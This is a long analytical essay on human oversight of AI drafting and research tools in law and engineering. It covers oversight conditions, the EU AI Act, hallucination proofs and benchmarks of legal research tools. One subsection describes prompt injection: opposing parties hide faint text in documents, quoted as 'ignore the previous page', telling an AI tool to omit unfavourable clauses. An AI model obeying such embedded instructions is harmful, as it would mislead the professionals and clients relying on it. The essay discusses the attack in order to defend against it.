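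Elish works from press coverage and official reports on a few famous accidents, so her study shows how the nearest person can end up blamed but not how often that happens. Her idea is also easy to apply too broadly, because a professional who takes the blame has not necessarily been treated unfairly. The New York lawyer sanctioned for invented citations, for example, had control over what he filed. The idea would better fit an engineer whose firm buys a design tool, promises the client a shorter schedule and allows one afternoon to review sixty generated sheets. If the design fails, the engineer may be blamed because their seal is on every sheet, and the schedule may never come up.

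### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that overseers are effective only if they can change the outcome (causal power), know enough to see when and how to do so (epistemic access), are able to act on that knowledge (self-control), and want to (fitting intentions).

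Lawyers and engineers have considerable causal power because they can refuse to sign or seal. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an unattractive option from one that only seems to exist, such as a stop button that does not work, so a lawyer who would miss a midnight deadline by refusing still has this power. An engineer would lose it if the contractor had already started building from the unsealed drawings and would not accept changes.

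Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, not perfect knowledge. A lawyer gains it by reading a cited case or comparing a factual claim with the evidence. An engineer who knows the site and the building code can recalculate a beam, but may find it harder to notice something missing from the plans, such as the safety features omitted in NSPE's Case 24-2. If the tool chose the layout, the engineer may also not know which constraints it accounted for.

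The self-control a professional needs includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A lawyer who has found thirty-nine correct citations may only glance at the fortieth, and an engineer may do the same near the end of a long set of drawings. If nothing goes wrong for some time, people can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

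An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives it proper weight against other interests. A lawyer also wants to win, and so may be slow to question a perfect precedent. When an engineer works for a fixed fee, a longer review reduces the firm's profit. Accountability can help, but it can also make things worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must write a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. They did not test this hypothesis, but it gives firms a reason to ask reviewers for the same explanation whether they accept or reject an output.

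Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. Someone who lacks one of them is therefore not morally responsible for the failure, though a signature or seal may still make that person legally responsible. They warn against using their account as a blueprint for legal responsibility, and they set no threshold for how much power or knowledge is enough. Still, the conditions help distinguish a moral crumple zone from a professional who failed to do the work.

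### Oversight as a job that someone has to design

Later research has moved from the individual overseer to the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output. In systemic oversight, people assess performance across many outputs and change the system or how the organisation uses it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the law and the relevant contracts. A lawyer who removes a false citation from one brief does not prevent another in the next, but a team that tracks false citations across the firm could find a pattern and withdraw the tool. The framework grew out of expert discussions, and the paper presents the conditions for effective oversight as an open research problem.

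In a small study reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system reached its grades and a way to contribute meaningfully.

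Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted that their corrections had any effect. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and they had no licence at stake. A firm could still apply the finding by telling reviewers what happened to the errors they reported.

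The 2026 study also draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between being part of a process and overseeing it. A person is part of the process if it cannot produce anything without their approval. An overseer stands outside the process and can correct what it produces. Someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. A court filing needs a lawyer's signature, but the signature alone does not show whether the lawyer examined the draft.

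Baum and Laux also ask whether the overseer's judgement is independent of the system. A person who reads the system's output first may adopt its framing of the problem. One promising remedy Green mentions is to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A lawyer could list the leading cases before opening the draft, and an engineer could estimate the main loads by hand. Both steps would use up some of the time the tool saves.

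Having no real choice also affects how overseers see their role. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding about their feelings does not show that they missed more errors. But it suggests that firms cannot make someone feel responsible just by putting their name on the output.

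### The EU's attempt to write the conditions into law

The European Union's AI Act tries to turn such conditions into legal duties. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems and applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, the design must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its results, reject or reverse them, and shut the system down. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

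Sterz and colleagues compared the Act with their own conditions. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements on understanding correspond to epistemic access. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, though its penalties give organisations a reason to comply. They also criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, and for leaving out the need to understand a system's inputs. That omission would matter to an engineer, because a correct calculation from the wrong soil data can still produce an unsafe foundation.

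Lawyers disagree about how much the Act demands. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, complains that such laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee the system. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. The list of abilities in Article 14 supports Bauer's reading. But it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a firm appointed and trained someone than to confirm that this person would notice an error, so Htin's complaint may still hold in practice.

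Most of the tools discussed here probably fall outside these articles. Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A law firm's tool for drafting a client's brief does not appear to be covered, even if it uses the same underlying model as a judge's research tool, which is.

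For engineering, the annex covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk under a separate part of the Act. The annex does not mention software that helps engineers draw plans or write reports. A tool that controls pressure in a water network could therefore be high-risk, while the tool used to design the network usually would not be. The annex also covers employment decisions, so an engineering firm may face stricter oversight rules when it uses AI to screen job applicants than when it uses AI to design bridges.

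Even where the duties apply, they are not yet in force. Bauer reports that the duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

### What a licence changes

Engineers and lawyers can reply that much of this evidence concerns people such as plant operators and police officers, who often work with systems that others chose and may have little say in how they use them. A licensed professional has years of training in the work the tool does, may refuse to approve its output, and can lose a livelihood by approving it carelessly. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, expertise improves epistemic access, the authority to refuse provides causal power, and the risk of losing the licence encourages fitting intentions.

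The reply defeats the broadest form of the criticism. Checking is possible for a lawyer with access to the cases or an engineer who can redo the calculation, and someone who may refuse to sign has some power. A partner who chooses the tool, sets the schedule and signs the brief has too much control to be a moral crumple zone.

But expertise and authority do not guarantee good oversight. Green cites research in which even experts deferred to automated systems. His evidence on American judges is especially relevant because they have legal training and full authority to depart from a risk score. They often override it, usually to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A single override need not be a mistake, since the judge may know something that the score leaves out. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score,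 which is much harder to defend.

A licence also does little to sustain attention. It gives a professional a reason to concentrate, but checking the fortieth citation is as tedious for a licensed lawyer as for anyone else. Measuring how many errors professionals miss requires experiments. A structural engineering licence also certifies knowledge of structures, not of where a particular AI tool tends to fail.

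The argument about responsibility holds up best, because it would apply even if professionals caught nearly every error. Vendors decide how a tool shows its uncertainty, and managers decide which tool to buy and how many hours to allow for review. The rules for lawyers cover some of these decisions by placing duties on partners, but in engineering, responsible charge rests with the individual engineer who seals the work. A licensing board can suspend that engineer's licence, but it cannot do the same to a software vendor or an unlicensed manager who is at fault.

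## The view that some AI risks are inherent

Human review would matter less if developers could eventually build AI tools that made no errors. Several computer scientists argue that this is impossible, and some have published proofs. If they are right, a firm has to plan for errors for as long as it uses an AI tool, even if later versions are better.

People who call AI risks inherent can mean different things. The broadest claim is about every computable model, meaning any system whose answers a computer could produce by following a program. This would include all of today's AI tools and any future ones that run on computers. A narrower claim is about models trained to predict text, and it leaves open whether a tool trained differently could avoid the errors. Another claim is about delegation, whether to an associate, a contractor or a program. The person who delegates doesn't see everything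 about how the work was done, and the other party may misread the task or lack a fact that the person who assigned it would have remembered.

It matters which of these someone means, because better training might remove an error caused by the training method, whereas an error caused by delegation would remain even if a junior colleague replaced the tool.

In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Maxine Setiawan, who works on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, said that human oversight matters because of "the inherent risk of AI". She said that AI, unlike other technologies, is not deterministic and can produce things its users did not expect. This explanation is common, but randomness is not the root of the problem. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the broadest of the proofs concerns models with no randomness.

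### A task that defeats every model

That proof comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of truth in the real world, so they used a simplified world in which every possible question has exactly one correct answer, determined by a "ground truth function". In this world, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

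The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The argument starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question, with each cell holding one model's answer to one question. The correct answers are then chosen to differ from those on the table's diagonal, so the correct answer to question 1 is something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table therefore gets at least one question wrong.

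One error per model might not matter much, so Xu and colleagues strengthened the rule. The correct answer to question 10 must now differ from the answers of models 1 to 10, and the correct answer to question 11 from those of models 1 to 11. Model 10 is therefore wrong about question 10 and every question after it. Because the list of questions never ends, each model makes infinitely many errors. Having a model check its own answers cannot eliminate these errors, because a model with a checking step is still a computable model.

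The mathematics is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The rule that a given model fails to reproduce may be a contrived one that nobody would want a tool to follow, and nothing in the proof connects that rule to contract law or the design of footings. The argument also doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. A structural-analysis program is computable too, so there is some rule it fails to reproduce, but engineers have never considered that a reason to distrust it.

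Xu and colleagues also give more realistic examples, in which a task needs more steps than the model has time for. One such task is listing every string of a given length in a two-character alphabet. Listing every possible state of a water network whose valves are either open or closed is a similar task for an engineer. Twenty valves allow 1,048,576 combinations, and each further valve doubles the number. A model with limited time can't list them all once the network is large enough. An engineer can't either, and both could truthfully reply that the list is too long.

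Most errors that worry professionals are not of this kind. Checking whether a court case exists takes very little computation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not explain errors on tasks within a model's abilities. They still conclude that nobody can use language models automatically for any safety-critical decision without aids such as a knowledge base or human control. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which does not show whether a particular safety-critical decision is among the tasks the model gets wrong.

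Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that the theorems hold within their framework but rejects the framework itself. He argues that real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a model could in theory memorise them all. He also objects to the assumption of a single correct answer, under which "I don't know" counts as an error. This assumption is especially odd for legal work, because two competent lawyers can write different briefs for the same client without either being wrong.

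### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Another reply is that the errors, though infinite in number, may rarely occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with a probability of one half for 1, one quarter for 2, one eighth for 3 and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a million.

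They proved that a model's probability of error can be like those numbers. Their proof uses a deliberately crude program, the Rote Memorizer, which stores the questions and answers in its training data. It repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again and otherwise returns a blank. With enough training data, almost every question that users ask will already be stored, so the probability of an error can be made as small as anyone likes.

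The conditions are demanding, however. All the answers in the training data must be acceptable, users must ask questions in the same proportions as the training data, and acceptable answers must not change over time. The amount of data needed can also be enormous. A question of only ten characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, has about 206 trillion possible forms. Real language has structure that the proof ignores, so Suzuki and colleagues do not claim that real models need this much data.

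Suzuki and colleagues' reply succeeds against the diagonal argument. If a legal research tool invents cases, the fault lies in its data or algorithms, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain it. But no vendor can promise a law firm data that meet all the conditions, since clients keep bringing new disputes. Suzuki and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a very small probability is negligible depends on the field. An engineer might accept a one-in-a-million chance of a misspelt heading but not the same chance of a bridge collapse.

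### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued for the narrower claim about models trained to predict text. Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model, partly to reduce false statements.

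The argument concerns arbitrary facts and calibrated language models. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, cannot be worked out from a rule the way the sum of two numbers can. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a certain probability have, on average, about that probability in ordinary text.

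Kalai and Vempala then used a method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good to estimate how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many facts are missing from it.

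A calibrated base model has to give about the right total probability to statements it has not seen, because new text would contain some of them. But nothing in its training data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and for arbitrary facts there are usually far more false ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

The proof assumes error-free training documents, each with at most one fact, drawn independently from an unchanging source. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Error-free data and an unchanging world make the model's task easier, so real models could do worse. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns have since found in simulations that hallucination varies with the novelty of the training set,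 as the theory predicts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99 per cent probability, a model's error rate on random arbitrary facts satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration.

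Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 20 per cent. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. A perfectly calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 18 per cent of the time if questions came up as often as they did in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model would do so no more than about 20 per cent of the time. With one million statements and the same share of single mentions, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8 per cent.

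The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. The other 80 million statements might all concern 5 million better-known people, in which case 80 per cent of the people in the data appear only once. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear only once, but they matter because their number can be used to estimate how many people are missing from the data.

The theorem does not show that invented court cases are inevitable, although Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting them. They note that references to publications usually appear many times in training data, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. The same should hold for well-known court decisions, though perhaps not for an obscure ruling that appears on one website. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for errors about a document that the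 user has supplied, because a program that could check each statement against the document could filter out the false ones. It may still be hard to judge whether a summary of a contract is fair, but for reasons outside the theorem.

In engineering, the theorem applies best to isolated facts, such as the groundwater level in a particular borehole in a particular month. It does not apply to a beam calculation, because the result follows from rules.

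Limited memory may explain some of what the theorem leaves out. A model has to compress what it learns into a fixed number of parameters, the numerical values set in training. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied the memorisation of random facts under such a limit. They found that, even with perfect data, the most efficient use of memory gives high confidence to some statements that are not facts. This could help explain invented citations, but the limit applies to what the model itself stores, and court decisions can be kept in a separate database without such compression.

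### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Arbitrary facts are only one case of a more general result. Kalai and colleagues considered a test on a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random errors. The test counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that the model generates errors at least about twice as often as the test misclassifies statements. If the test misclassifies 10 per cent of the statements, at least about 20 per cent of what the model generates will be wrong. The exact bound is lower if the model is poorly calibrated or if there are few possible errors compared with valid statements.

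The result is useful because it draws attention to why the sorting fails, and some of the reasons are temporary. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and reached the right answer, 1. A better model fixed an error that might have looked like a basic limit of language models. When a tool confuses units in a load calculation, the error is more like miscounting letters than getting an unknown birthday wrong.

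Other causes of error are harder to remove. Some problems, such as breaking a strong cipher, take too much computation for any practical system. Training data contain mistakes, which models may repeat. Users also ask questions unlike those in the training data, as an engineer might about an unusual retaining wall. The theorem does not establish how much each cause contributes to a particular tool's error rate, so a firm cannot use it to decide whether the next version will be good enough.

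### Declining to answer and looking things up

A model that may decline to answer can avoid much of this. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system would not hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated in their sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same argument for general readers, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some real questions have no available answer.

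Some readers have missed this part. Illinois Tech's library guide *hallucinations are inherent to ai* calls hallucinations inevitable and lists the paper by Kalai and colleagues among its sources.

Declining to answer is effective, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten widely used tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

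They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a test deducted nine points for each error, a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline. Answering would raise its expected score only if that chance were above 90 per cent. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, also recommends negative marks for errors. Nothing in the mathematics prevents developers from adopting such scores, so this source of error is not inherent in any of the three senses. It persists because a model that declines more often does worse on the usual rankings.

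*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats declining to answer as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. A legal research tool that declined every question would never mislead a lawyer, but it would be useless. In practice, a firm has to decide how many unanswered questions it will accept to avoid one false answer.

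Giving up calibration does not remove the trade-off. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's framework to show that a model which produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone would not solve this. The result could affect drafting tools, because almost every brief contains sentences that nobody has written before. But the framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for legal analysis, where precedents make some conclusions far more plausible than others.

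Looking things up also helps, because it gives the model information it did not have to memorise. Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem about any single computable model does not apply to systems that use outside knowledge in this way, though they doubt how well such systems will scale. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis supports having the model consult a database of facts as it writes. This is a strong remedy for invented cases, because a program can be made to cite only what it has found.

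Kalai and colleagues note that even with search, training a model for the usual tests encourages it to guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. A firm might add another model to detect false statements, but Bowen Xu argues that the detector will also encounter cases unlike those in its training data. The detector can still reduce errors substantially, especially if it fails on different questions from the model it checks.

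### Missing facts and changing rules

The more persuasive reasons to expect permanent errors come from the conditions of professional work, which the theorems mostly leave out. One is that people often do not record information the tool needs. A contractor may have buried a fuel tank forty years ago without marking it on any plan. A client may have told a partner by telephone that she would never settle with her brother. A tool that works from the file can design a foundation that suits the recorded ground conditions but not the actual ones, or draft a sensible settlement offer that the client will hate.

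Kalai and colleagues set such cases aside, calling them "latent context". In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can identify the error from the question and answer alone. A tool could reduce the risk by asking more questions, and an engineer could reduce it by ordering more boreholes. Some risk would remain, because the engineer tests only a small part of the ground and may not know what to ask.

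Any delegation carries this risk. A junior engineer given the same file would not know about the tank either. But a person can walk over the site and notice a filler pipe in the grass, which most drafting tools cannot do. The engineer in NSPE's Case 24-2 had observed the site for over a year, and no uploaded data set could fully replace that experience.

Laws and building codes also change. Bowen Xu lists environmental change as a source of error in both people and machines, although he would call the result outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. The High Court's *Mazur* ruling on delegation, for example, stood from September 2025 until the Court of Appeal reversed it in March 2026. A model whose training data ended between those dates could mislead a solicitor after the reversal by describing the law as it stood that winter.

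A tool with an up-to-date database can avoid most of this. But someone has to update it, and the tool has to work out which rule applies, since an older edition of a code may still govern a project that began before the change. Lawyers also advise on how a court is likely to rule, and Bowen Xu's general argument is strongest for these predictions. Any learner has a limited past to go on, and nothing guarantees that the future will resemble it.

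He concludes from this that any system that has to work in an open-ended world will inevitably hallucinate. This is convincing if hallucinating means making errors, but less so if it means presenting false statements as fact, because a tool can describe a prediction as uncertain. For example, a lawyer who tells a client that an appeal will probably succeed has not stated a falsehood if the appeal fails.

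### Instructions hidden in documents

People cause some errors deliberately. Lawyers receive documents from opponents, and engineers receive them from suppliers and contractors. These documents can contain text meant for the AI tool, such as an instruction to leave out an unfavourable clause. The text may be too small or faint for a person to notice.

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text. A paralegal who reads "ignore the previous page" in an opponent's letter knows that the opponent has no authority to give orders. Developers can train a model to make the same distinction and can filter incoming documents, but neither measure is guaranteed to work. Past tests also don't reliably predict whether a defence will hold, because an attacker can study it and try something new.

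None of the theorems discussed here shows that the problem is permanent. A future design might separate instructions from documents more reliably. For now, a firm can limit the damage more easily than it can rule out the attack. A tool that can only draft a summary may mislead its reader, but one that can also send emails and change files may do harm before anyone reads its output.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

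In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the structure of some systems makes serious accidents inevitable, even if their designers and operators are careful. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack, so operators have no time to work out what is happening.

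Perrow thought that an accident of this kind required both complexity and tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out a muddle. A dam is tightly coupled, but the ways it can fail are easier to foresee. In a nuclear plant, which is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sometimes combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

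Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, where a stuck valve, closed backup valves and missing indicators together misled the operators. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, disputed this account in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), arguing that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain the accident well and that Perrow's theory fits few accidents. Hopkins has a point, since the plant had been running for weeks with a leaking valve in its cooling system. If better management would have prevented the accident, it was not inevitable.

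A lawyer who uses a tool to draft a letter is working in a loosely coupled system, because the draft can wait until the next morning. An agentic system that reads an incoming filing, calculates the deadline, drafts a response and tells the client is more tightly coupled. A design model that carries a changed load through to the beam sizes, quantities and steel order without stopping is also more tightly coupled. An error early in either chain could affect several later steps before a person sees it.

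Firms have some choice in how they connect their tools. They can require approval before the steel order goes out, or keep the deadline calculation separate from the drafting. Both measures lose some of the speed the firm bought the tool for, so there will be pressure to drop them. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful as a warning about how firms connect their tools than as evidence that accidents with legal or engineering AI are unavoidable.

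### Human error

Replacing the tool with a person would not bring the risk to zero. A lawyer asked for a stranger's birthday will usually be wrong too, unless they admit they don't know. Bowen Xu notes that people make the same broad kinds of error as machines. They rely on rules that no longer hold, generalise wrongly from a few cases and misremember things they once knew. For instance, many people remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he did not. If human reasoning is computable, which philosophers dispute, the diagonal argument applies to people too.

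Machine errors can still spread further than human ones. An engineer's misunderstanding of a code affects their own projects, but a fault in a widely used model can produce the same mistake in many firms at once.

The standard of care has never required professionals to be infallible, and clients have always hired engineers and lawyers who might make mistakes. A proof that a tool will sometimes err therefore does not show that using it is unacceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often the tool errs, how serious the errors are, how well a person would have done without it, and whether further safeguards would be worth the money and effort.

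## The view that the risks can be reduced to an acceptable level

Engineers do not expect anything they build to be perfectly safe, so they choose a level of safety, design to it and accept the risk that remains. Many engineers, software companies and regulators think about AI tools in the same way. They can accept the proofs that a tool will always make some errors, because few of those proofs give an error rate that applies to real work. They care about the residual risk, and they believe a firm can make it small enough.

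Firms already accept occasional errors from junior engineers and associates, and an AI tool is easier to test than they are. A firm can run a tool on a thousand tasks with known answers and count its errors, which it could hardly ask of an associate. It can then add safeguards that work in different ways, so that one catches errors another misses. Suppose a tool invents one citation in 100. If a database check catches 95 per cent of the invented citations and a human reader catches 90 per cent of the rest, only one citation in 20,000 will be invented and go undetected.

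The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks until the residual risk is acceptable, though it does not define "acceptable".

### How much safety is enough

An older British test of whether a risk has been reduced enough comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The law required the Coal Board, which owned the mine, to make its roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Board objected to the cost. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith wrote that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

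Parliament later used the phrase "reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and safety engineers call the test "as low as reasonably practicable". It is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Suppose a firm expects errors in AI-generated drainage designs to cause £10,000 of damage a year, and an extra check would prevent nearly all of it. If the check costs £12,000, the firm should still pay for it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If it costs £500,000, the firm can reasonably decline. Asquith set no exact ratio. The person who creates the risk has to justify not taking further precautions.

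Engineers also state some of the risks they accept. The main American standard for structural loads, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), sets earthquake loads in most of the country so that an ordinary building has about a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in 50 years. Anyone can read that figure and argue that it is too high, and an owner who wants a safer building can pay for one. A firm that uses an AI drafting tool rarely has a comparable figure. To apply the test, the firm needs to know how often the tool fails and how much each further safeguard would help.

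### Retrieving sources before answering

Vendors of legal AI tools rely heavily on retrieval. The tool searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, then gives those passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

Retrieval prevents most invented cases if the program links only to documents it has found. But the search may return the wrong documents, since two cases can use similar words under different law, and the model may misread the right ones. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, about notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The answer cited a real case by a different judge, probably because one of the parties was called William Luther. LexisNexis said that year that its promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free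 of hallucinations, which was true of this answer in the narrow sense that the cited case existed.

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of such tools. They registered 202 legal questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated even more often. Several of Westlaw's answers stated the opposite of what the court had decided, and one described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on federal law.

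These results are out of date, because the test used the products of spring 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. Many of the questions also targeted known weaknesses, such as recent changes in the law or a false assumption by the user, so the rates do not measure how often a tool fails in typical work at a law firm.

A later test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, was more favourable to AI. *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The AI products scored between 78 and 81 per cent for accuracy when they gave an answer. Their overall scores, which also counted the quality of sources and presentation, were between 74 and 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the lawyers.

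This supports the comparison with human work, although the lawyers may have lost marks because their answers were shorter. Fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication and had a customer relationship with at least one vendor that stayed. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing.

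*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested two of those leaders on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law and compared their answers with tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent, when answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50. Westlaw's tool found 91 per cent of the provisions in the tables, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI missed 71 per cent of the provisions.

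The group's own tool, STARA, scored 83 per cent. When Afane and colleagues checked its apparent errors, 135 turned out to be provisions that the government's lawyers had missed, and the corrected score was 92 per cent. This is good evidence that a specialised tool can find things a team of experts overlooks. But they made this full check only for their own tool. A smaller check of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw found that only five were in fact correct. They also had to condense the background information for each Westlaw question to fit a 300-character limit. The study tested only one field of law. Because the questions and products differ so much from those of 2024, the scores do not show whether legal research tools in general have improved.

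### Checking citations automatically

A citation checker extracts each citation from a finished draft, looks it up in a database and compares the case name, page number and quotation with the original. More advanced checkers use a language model to assess whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

Such checks still matter because newer models do not always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate of false citations fell from about 25 per cent for early models to 1.23 per cent for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since released newer models, but a firm can't assume that an update will make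 fewer errors.

Liu and colleagues then planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs, added AI-written summaries of cases, and tested how well language models with search tools could find the errors. GPT-5 found 84 per cent of them, but only 41 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong, which amounts to roughly 120 false alarms for every 100 errors. Claude Code, an agentic system running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found 63 per cent but raised only about 20 false alarms for every 100 errors.

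Most of the models found over 80 per cent of the nonexistent cases. But even GPT-5 found only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers, partly because many page numbers are available only in paid databases. Half the excerpts from legal briefs contained an error, a much higher rate than in a careful lawyer's draft. With fewer real errors to find, a larger share of the alarms would be false, and a busy lawyer might start to ignore them.

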